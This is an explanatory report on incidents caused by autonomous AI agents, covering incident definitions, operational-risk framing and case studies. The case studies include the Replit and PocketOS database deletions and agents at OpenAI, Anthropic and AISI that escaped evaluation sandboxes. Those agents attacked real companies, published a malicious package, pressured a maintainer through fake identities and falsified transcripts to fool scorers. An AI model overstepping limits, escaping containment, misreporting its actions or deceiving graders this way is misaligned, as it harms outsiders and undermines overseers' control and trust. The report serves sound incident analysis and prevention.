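# Incidents caused by autonomous AI agents: how often they happen and how they are managed as operational risk

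## What counts as an agent incident, and what operational risk means

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, an online service for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists the case among 487 publicly disclosed events that involve AI agents.

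An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools (files, code, a browser, an account) to reach a goal someone has given it. The goal distinguishes it from a chatbot that answers a question. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that most AI systems carry out an isolated task in one or a few exchanges, whereas an agent works towards its goal over many steps and can change things around it as it goes. Vendors use the word more loosely. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a manual for the editors of a public archive of AI harms, therefore reserves the label for systems that demonstrably carried out consequential, multi-step work. A system does not qualify just because it has access to tools or is marketed as an agent.

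An agent usually involves four parties. The developer trains the model. The deployer puts the agent to work and grants it access. The user gives it day-to-day instructions, and the outside victim may not know the agent exists until it has caused harm. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a developer that tests its own agent is also the deployer. Official documents often use "operator" to mean whoever is running the agent at the time.

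### Four kinds of event

"AI agent causes damage" can describe four different kinds of event. For example, an office that manages rented flats might use an agent to read the mail, keep the ledger and pay suppliers, with the office manager required to approve any payment above $5,000.

Misuse is the most familiar case. For example, a clerk tells an agent to record repairs that never happened and pay the bill into his own account, and the agent does so.

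In a prompt injection, an attacker redirects an agent by planting text in material it reads. For example, a fraudster might send an invoice to an office where an agent pays the bills, and include a line with new bank details for the office's roofing firm. The agent treats that line as an instruction and sends the next roofing payment to the fraudster.

In a plain malfunction, an agent does its assigned job badly while staying within its limits, and no one intends harm. For example, it might misread a plumber's bill of $480 as $4,800 and pay it.

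In an uninstructed action, the agent does something that neither the operator nor an attacker directed it to do. The manager asks the agent to clear all overdue bills by Friday, and one of them is for $9,000. The manager is relying on an approval rule that the accounting software doesn't enforce. The agent finds that it can approve the bill from its own account, does so, and pays it.

An agent incident is an event in which an agent's own action caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. Each of these cases qualifies because the agent itself moved the money. The office has to guard against the clerk by restricting who may instruct the agent, and against the fraudster by controlling what the agent will accept as an instruction. A check on amounts would have caught the plumber's bill, but only a change to the agent's access would have stopped the $9,000 payment.

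The distinction between malfunction and uninstructed action is the least clear, because nobody directs a malfunction either. Nobody told the agent to overpay the plumber, for example. The $9,000 payment counts as an uninstructed action because it exceeded a limit. This test ignores motive, so it treats an agent that misunderstood the limit the same as one that disregarded it. If the reports are right, the Replit deletion was also an uninstructed action, because there was an explicit freeze. Kumar and colleagues do not make this distinction in their main classification, so their 92 "safety failures", events that no adversary triggered, can include both.

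### The October 2026 definition

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave uninstructed action an official name, "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the agencies' term for what most of the field calls AI. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) opens with the definition and sets out ten voluntary practices, meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

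A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise a policy, control or security measure the operator imposed to set the task's scope or preserve people's ability to oversee it. The policy may be implicit. The incident can happen in development, evaluation or ordinary use, and need not affect outsiders. The definition does not require harm, so the $9,000 payment is a control incident even if the roof is sound and the office owed the money.

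A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Suppose the bookkeeper notices on Thursday, with the $9,000 bill already in the queue, that the agent's account can approve payments, and removes that permission before the agent uses it. This is a near miss, and the office learns from it where a control was missing.

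The most important word in the definition is "uninstructed", which NIST, NSA and CISA use for an action that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed. An agent that obeys text planted by an adversary is therefore acting on instructions, and so is a model acting on a backdoor that someone deliberately hid in it. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review call "uninstructed" the critical qualifier and reduce it to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The definition does not mention the ordinary user, who may be neither operator nor adversary. If a junior clerk asks the agent in good faith to pay the $9,000 but has no authority to do so, it is unclear whether the payment counts as uninstructed.

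Five months earlier, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of workshop slides by NIST staff, had proposed dividing incidents into two categories. The first was attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection. The second was "AI-induced" incidents, in which the use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm, and it included misuse. The October definition is narrower because it leaves out misuse, but wider because it doesn't require harm.

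A control incident also differs from the usual security incident in that the AI system is the source rather than the target. US law defines a cybersecurity incident by what happens to information or an information system, for instance that someone without lawful authority jeopardises its confidentiality, integrity or availability. One event can be both kinds of incident, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers without direction from anyone. But a control incident may have nothing to do with computer security. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, unauthorised contact with outside parties and the unauthorised operation of physical machinery. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that conventional security reporting assumes a malicious attacker and a victim who runs the attacked system. In the office example there is no intruder, because the agent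 belongs to the company and uses an account the company gave it.

### When nobody yet knows the cause

On Monday morning the office knows only that money has gone. All four events leave much the same line on the bank statement.

To tell them apart, someone has to reconstruct what the agent read, what it held in memory, and which tools it called in what order. This is harder than tracing an error in ordinary software because an agent may combine tools and outside data while it runs. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the conditions behind an incident may therefore never have existed during testing. The records may also be gone, since the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months and an attacker who works in small steps may go unnoticed for longer. The same researchers add that the people involved can give different accounts of an incident, and that there may be no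 single true one.

Uninstructed action is the hardest of the four to establish because an investigator must rule out an instruction, and can do so only as well as the logs allow. Even well-sourced public cases can be disputed. Kumar and colleagues required a supporting source and a verbatim quotation for each of their 487 records and had a second person review them all, but still flagged the agent's causal role as debatable in 113. That flag concerns whether the agent itself acted or, for example, a person acted on its output, which is easier to establish than why the agent acted. Investigators therefore often can't call an event a "control incident" until late in an investigation, so the term is a poor label for a first report.

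### Incident, hazard and near harm

Other bodies define incidents by the harm they cause. In *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. In June 2025, for example, researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, pass data to outsiders. Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to any customer, so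 the demonstration counts as a hazard under the OECD's definitions, not an incident.

The AI Incident Database records "alleged harm or near harm". "Alleged" means that the editors do not rule on whether each claim is true. "Near harm" is stricter than the agencies' definition of a near miss, because Atherton and McGregor require that something independent of the system prevented the harm. For example, a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but it usually would not count if the robot detected its own fault and shut down.

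The three definitions give different answers when applied to the office. The answers in the table hold if the facts became public and the roofer in the last row was owed the money.

| Event in the office | Control incident? | OECD incident? | AI Incident Database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk has the agent pay him for false repairs | No, a person directed it | Yes, as harm to property | Yes, as misuse |
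| Planted text sends the roofer's money to a fraudster | No, an attacker directed it | Yes, as harm to property | Yes, as a security event |
| Agent overpays the plumber | Only if the error compromised a limit | Yes, if the money is lost | Yes, if the loss is more than ordinary friction |
| Agent approves the $9,000 bill itself | Yes | No, at most a hazard | No, unless harm was close |

A developer could therefore truthfully report a dozen control incidents in a year and no incidents under the OECD's definition. Nobody can add the two counts together or use one to check the other.

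Loss of control is a separate concept. It is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The office manager has not lost control in this sense, because withdrawing the agent's access on Monday will stop it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reviewed how others use the term and found that they mostly mean a failure to constrain the AI itself, often without defining control. They propose defining control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, control can fail at one level and hold at another, as when the office lost control of a payment but kept control of its accounts.

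### Operational risk

Losses of this sort fall under operational risk, a category companies had long before they had agents. The standard definition, from the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets), is the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The document is part of the international rules on how much capital banks must hold. The definition includes legal risk, which covers fines, penalties, punitive damages and private settlements. It excludes reputational risk and strategic risk, such as a bad decision about which business to enter. For daily management, however, the Basel Committee asks banks to consider both where appropriate, in its guidance *Operational risk* (2026).

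All four office events fit the definition of operational risk. The dishonest clerk falls under people, the fraudster's invoice is an external event, the misread bill is a failed system, and the approval rule that existed only in the manager's head is an inadequate process. The office can book the loss before anyone has determined what the agent was doing, which helps when the cause is unclear.

Another limitation of the category is that it measures only loss to the firm, so harm to an outside victim counts only when it costs the firm money, for instance through a fine or a settlement. A control incident that costs the firm nothing would not appear among the losses. The event records that the Basel Committee describes partly address this, since they typically include near misses and list the date an event occurred separately from the date somebody discovered it.

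### Exposure, rate and severity

Whether agents are becoming more dangerous is not something a count of incidents can settle. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show that a raw count mixes at least three things: how much people use the systems, how often use leads to harm, and how readily anyone reports it. They call the first of these exposure, the opportunity for harm to occur. For agents it is the amount of activity in which an incident could happen, measured in runs, hours or actions. The incident rate is incidents divided by exposure. In simplified form:

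recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × share of incidents reported

Suppose the office's agent makes 2,000 payments in spring and gets two wrong. By autumn the office has taken on more buildings, and the agent makes 10,000 payments and gets five wrong. The number of errors has more than doubled, but the error rate has halved, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. Whether the rate rises or falls can also depend on the unit. If agents take on longer jobs, incidents per run can rise while incidents per action fall.

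Severity is the size of the harm or loss from one incident. Money lost and people affected are fairly easy to count. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's explanation of its definitions, also lists aspects that are harder to measure, such as damage to reputation and whether the harm can be reversed. NIST, NSA and CISA base the severity of a control incident on what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems, but they leave a scoring scheme to future work.

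Expected loss is exposure multiplied by rate and average severity. If a wrong payment costs the office $400 on average, its loss rises from $800 in spring to $2,000 in autumn, even though the agent has become more reliable. The average can be very misleading, because a single $90,000 payment to the wrong account would outweigh years of small errors.

The office can find its exposure in its own ledger, but Mengesha and colleagues note that for AI in general, data on deployment and use either do not exist or are not public for most types of harm.

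## How an ordinary task turns into an incident

The $9,000 payment in the office example became an incident in six steps:

1. Someone gives the agent a goal. The manager wants all overdue bills paid.
2. The agent meets an obstacle. One bill is above the $5,000 limit and nobody has approved it.
3. The agent holds, or finds, more access than the task needs. Its account can approve payments as well as make them.
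4. The agent acts outside the intended scope. It approves the bill itself.
5. No check stops a step that is hard to reverse. The software doesn't enforce the approval rule, and the bank sends the money.
6. People notice late, or the agent misreports the result. On Friday the manager sees a list of paid bills, and only on Monday does anyone ask who approved them.

Most of these steps are harmless on their own. Agents often run into obstacles, and many accounts have permissions that nobody uses. A loss occurs only when the whole sequence happens, so one working control partway through can prevent it. Two companies have described real cases in enough detail to show where that control was missing.

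### Replit, July 2025

The Replit deletion affected SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. Jason Lemkin of SaaStr was building an app for its members by giving Replit's agent instructions in plain English. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database after nine days and more than 100 hours of work. The database held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

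The agent hit a small obstacle when some database queries came back empty, and it responded with destructive commands. SaaStr writes that it "panicked" (SaaStr's quotation marks) but doesn't explain why an empty result led to a deletion.

The agent already had all the access it needed. At the time, Replit apps used one database for both testing and live customer data. SaaStr had assumed there were two, and considers that assumption its own mistake.

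Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated it in eleven all-caps warnings. But the freeze existed only in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's design made it impossible to enforce one. Replit also had no planning-only mode, so the agent could still make changes when Lemkin only wanted to discuss the project.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back because it had destroyed every version. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that rollbacks covered database changes, according to Replit's own quick-start guide. SaaStr did recover its data, but writes that the false answer nearly prevented this. It accuses the agent of lying and of trying to conceal the deletion. SaaStr also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the agent could have given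 a confident wrong answer without trying to conceal anything.

Separate development and production databases would have stopped the incident at the access step. Replit's chief executive announced that separation within 72 hours, along with a default that confines the agent to the development copy. With these changes, the agent could have ignored all eleven warnings and destroyed only test data. Replit also promised a planning-only mode, but SaaStr doubts that it would enforce a freeze.

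### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, the company had Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working in its staging environment, a copy of the software for testing changes. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

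The agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The deletion required a token, a digital key that lets software act on an account, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says he didn't know it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single request, which took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored with it.

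Within ten minutes, Crane had publicly contacted Railway's chief executive, but the data was already gone. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

By Crane's account, he had waited 30 hours for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, instead describes a 30-hour outage.

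Railway recovered the data, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the company keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen. In this case the misleading information about recovery came from the hosting platform, while the agent readily admitted what it had done.

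The two companies disagree about whether Railway tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that every token can do everything. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that this token had the widest access possible. A narrower token might not have prevented the incident, because those limits restrict where a token works more than what it can do there, and a token that manages a live service's domains probably needs access to the live project.

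A delay before deletions became permanent would have been a more reliable control. Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but deletions requested through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API requests. If it had done so a week earlier, Crane could have undone the deletion that afternoon, regardless of which token the agent had found.

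### Failures at low and high autonomy

Two cases can't show what is typical. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns across many more incidents. They started with the 3,754 records held on 17 June 2026 by two public archives, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which also covers AI controversies. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, the archives' "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates.

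They then checked each candidate against its press reports. They dropped 135 because the system was not an agent, 52 because it had caused no actual failure, and 68 because the failure did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. That left 695. To test the search, they also screened 280 of the records it had excluded and found 23 that belonged in the set. If the same share holds for the rest, the search missed about 230 incidents, or one in four of those it should have found. All 23 fit the existing categories.

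Two of the researchers developed the 12 categories, called "failure modes", by describing what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouping the descriptions, and revising the groups over more than sixteen rounds. When both researchers coded 139 incidents separately, their agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the modes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

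The researchers also coded how much the agent did alone. In a low-autonomy case, a person took part in each contribution the system made. In a high-autonomy case, the agent took the lead and the person only delegated, approved or observed. The 453 low-autonomy incidents involve many systems that few people would call agents, such as Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The researchers kept this group as a baseline for the 242 high-autonomy cases. One incident can appear under several modes.

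| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | The user can't see what the agent has done, is doing or will do next | 19 | 19 |
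| Insufficient control | The user can't easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user understood they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
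| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, without success | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Nobody can undo the action or put the result right | 22 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Behaviour moves away from the intended role over repeated use | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Access granted for one purpose carries over into others | 16 | 28 |
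| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the system for support or judgment | 49 | 5 |

All 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy. Boundary violations make up about 38% of each group, so overstepping is not limited to highly autonomous agents. The levels differ in whether the user can reject a result before it takes effect. When a student asked an image tool for a more professional headshot, it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes, but she could discard the picture. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, the agent bought a dozen and charged about $31 to his card.

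High-autonomy incidents differed most from the others in whether people had time to intervene. People had no real chance to do so in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents, compared with 6 of the 453 others. Wang and colleagues give PocketOS as an example of having no time to intervene. They classify the Replit incident as "insufficient control" because the agent did not follow a rule set in advance.

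Trying to stop an agent doesn't always work. A director of alignment at Meta saw an agent built on OpenClaw begin to delete her inbox and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. It had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and shut it down. People other than the agent's user may have no way to intervene. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and then could not restore that person's place.

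Approval rules can also fail. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, assigned a coding agent called Kiro to fix a bug. The agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, so the usual sign-off by two people did not stop it. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, and an AWS service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

The counts in the table reflect what journalists reported, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences between them. Most high-autonomy cases also come from the later years of the 2016–2026 record, so some of the contrast may reflect newer products or changing news coverage.

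### Excess permission or model disposition

There are two competing explanations for cases like Replit and PocketOS. The first is excess permission. The agent had a goal, its access allowed what it did, and nothing stopped it. Another agent in its place might well have done the same, so the remedy is to remove that access. The second is the model's disposition, a tendency to cross limits it knows about. An agent "knew" of a limit if the limit was in the text it was working from and it could apply that limit correctly. In that case, the remedy is to change the model's training or choose another model.

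Both agents could delete live data because they had more access than their tasks required. But that doesn't explain why they did it when nobody had asked for a deletion.

The Replit incident is better evidence that an agent crossed a limit it had been given. The freeze was explicit, it covered the action, and Lemkin had repeated it many times. But his warnings may no longer have been in the text the model was processing when it ran the commands, because a model can take in only so much text at once and this project had gone on for more than 100 hours.

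The PocketOS incident is less clear on this point. The agent later cited a rule against destructive commands, but the rule as quoted concerns git, a system for storing versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Crane says his project also had explicit safety rules. The agent's answer mentions one of them, an order never to guess, which is too general to settle whether the agent was allowed to delete a volume. But nobody had given this agent a key for the job. It went looking for one outside its task, which is hard to explain by permission alone.

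The deletion may also have been a simple mistake. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If that is true, it overstepped by deleting anything without asking, but it destroyed the live database by accident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* classifies the case under "lack of capability or robustness" and marks it as unintentional. These labels are only weak evidence of a mistake, because a machine assigned them and they record only how the cause is presented.

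The agents' confessions are weaker evidence than they seem. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation in front of it. The news site Futurism considers Crane's account not wholly reliable because it relies so heavily on the agent's own diagnosis. In the Replit case, Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". The confession that Wang and colleagues quote repeats those words almost exactly, so it can't show that the agent was taking the freeze into account before he asked.

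Wang and colleagues favour the set-up as the explanation, arguing that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is deployed and not on the model alone. Both deletions support this as an explanation for the size of the damage. But their method could not have detected a disposition in the model, because they coded only what the press reports could show and deliberately left out intentions and mental states. They also did not compare the same model on the same task under different set-ups, which they recommend for future evaluations.

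The people giving these accounts also have a stake in them. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and he put off the question of the model's responsibility. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's deletion rule was at fault, but he stresses that the agent acted on its own interpretation of the task, and he recommends Railway's tools for agents.

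### Evidence that would separate the two

An experiment could go further than either company's account. A researcher would build a harmless copy of the PocketOS set-up, with the same task, the same faulty credential and the same token in an unrelated file. Each version would need many runs, since a model may act differently from one run to the next. Three changes would be informative:

- **Swap the model and keep everything else.** If nearly every model deletes the volume, the set-up is the better explanation. If one model does so in 30 runs out of 100 and another in none, the model matters.
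- **Add a plain rule against deleting storage or using keys from other files.** An agent that stops had probably lacked a clear limit. An agent that carries on, and can state the rule correctly when asked, fits the disposition explanation.
- **Tell the agent that the volume holds live customer data.** If it no longer deletes the volume, the original event was probably a mistake about the facts.

Narrowing the token's permissions would prevent the deletion whatever the cause. It would therefore reveal less about why the deletion happened, but a deployer can restrict access without waiting to learn what role the model played.

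After an incident, the best evidence is a complete log of what led up to the harmful action. It would show whether the limit was still in the model's context, whether the agent mentioned it in its working notes, and what else the agent tried first. Notes in which the agent acknowledged the freeze and then planned a way around it would be strong evidence of disposition, while notes describing the live database as a test copy would suggest an error. Crane's account includes the final request and the agent's later explanation, but not the steps between the credential problem and the deletion. SaaStr's account has no log of the commands either. Developers can more easily tell disposition from error when an agent oversteps during training or testing, because they can keep the whole log and run the same model again.

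## Incidents at AI developers and evaluators in 2026

In July 2026, the developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), all of which test AI agents, discovered that their agents had acted against real outsiders. AISI is a government body that looks for risks in advanced models before their public release. All three organisations had transcripts of what their agents did, which the published accounts of the Replit and PocketOS deletions lack.

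The incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which an agent tries to break into a practice target so that testers can learn how much damage the model could do if misused. Testers switch off the filters that block such work in public products, so containment depends mostly on the sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which the agent runs.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

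Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they could use a sandboxed machine and fetch software packages from an internal store, but were not supposed to reach the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

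The package store was the weak point because many agents shared one login to it and it had internet access, which they lacked. The agents left each other messages there, then exploited flaws in the store to get online. They found login details that Hugging Face users had publicly exposed and used them to gain access.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account belonging to a customer of a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1", and took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected, but the agents compromised part of its research infrastructure.

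OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received an unsolvable task by mistake. They believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained an answer as well as whether it was right, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how it worked.

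The agents' working notes also show that they realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. This suggests that the models' disposition contributed, not just excess permission. At least one agent refused, and a reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes its notes, in which it calls the uploads to Hugging Face malicious.

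Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, apparently to deceive the scorer rather than people. The investigation was limited to six days on site, concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and did not cover OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say they mentioned every important removal.

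### What OpenAI had noticed before the breach

The behaviour began on 8 May, during a training task unrelated to hacking. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. This made the task impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to break into the package store to get online, but failed.

By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. Around that time, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.

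On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store to communicate and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity knocked the store offline, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store down, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response knew how much the agents were communicating. On 8 July, agents again gained access to the internet.

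Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert notified OpenAI of separate agent activity inside its own systems. While investigating this activity on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

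OpenAI therefore took eight days to detect anything after the first compromise of Hugging Face's servers. By then, 54 days had passed since its staff first saw agents on the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the breach as much a failure of alignment (the model's own behaviour) as of security.

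### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by 24 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them.

In each case, the agent had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the agent was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other. The prompts also did not specify which systems were out of bounds.

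The three models went wrong in different ways:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's web domain. When the agent had trouble reaching the practice target, it broke into the real company instead. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. This happened in four separate runs. In all four, the agent recognised that the system was real and carried on.
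- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that had no part in the exercise. The agent collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.
- **An internal research model** could not reach its practice target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine sat in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped, without anyone telling it to.

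Anthropic found a fourth case in August, when it was collecting transcripts for METR and discovered a batch that its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried and failed to abort its task, then broken into an outside system. According to Hindustan Times, the model also read a user's personal information there.

All four are control incidents under the October definition only because it includes implicit limits. The operator had told the agents to attack something but never wrote down that real targets were forbidden, because it had assumed the agents could reach only fictional ones.

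### Mistaken belief or disregard

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The agents had been misinformed about the internet, and in their notes they repeatedly called what they found a simulation.

Anthropic then tested that explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from various points in the log and changing the information available to it. In its later alignment assessment, Anthropic withdrew the July interpretation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

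Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of a real system, but rarely did so while pursuing the task. In one test, separate copies of the model looked at each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation and judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the agent had clearly labelled the evidence as real in its notes for only about 1% of its actions.

Another test strengthened the signs that the network was real just before the agent committed to publishing the package. In 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, the agent then acknowledged in its notes that the target might be real. It went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns with or without the stronger signs.

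Telling the agent outright that the machine was live on the public internet worked much better. After reading this, the agent never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Reminding the agent which systems were in scope also worked, but the effect faded. The agent stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it.

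Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and to recklessness, meaning that it kept trying to solve the task even where this could do harm. The experiments support that view, but Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the machines had been cut off from the internet as planned. The reruns also have weaknesses, because they started partway through the log, when the agent had already begun its course of action, and because Anthropic relied on AI models to grade most of the results.

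The reruns also make the internal model's decision to stop less reassuring. When Anthropic restarted that model from earlier points in its log, the model kept attacking in most reruns, and Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky. In July, the company had said cautiously that the pattern was consistent with newer models behaving better. METR is investigating all four incidents independently.

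### AISI's 122 runs

AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools for a cybersecurity challenge. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintain the project, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

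The agent also sent people messages and files to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it sent. One agent left public offers to collaborate and instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A member of the public who was suspicious of one file opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but notes that in several cases only the vigilance of individual people prevented it.

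The agents had unrestricted internet access and were not instructed to leave real people alone, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. As at OpenAI, an impossible task seems to have encouraged agents to look for solutions elsewhere. This is only a partial explanation, because some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

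The first of the 19 actions took place on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring caught the activity on 28 July, when it flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within about an hour.

AISI is less sure than Anthropic about what the agents believed. So far, it has found mixed evidence about when they understood that they were acting on real people.

### Disclosures from the autumn

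On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed an event that had no outside victim. Hindustan Times reports that, after a reset of its context (the text the model was working from), an agent wrote uninstructed scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran the scripts and sent no email. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt injection attacks.

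The event fits the agencies' definition of a near miss if somebody could reasonably have foreseen that the agent would run what it had written.

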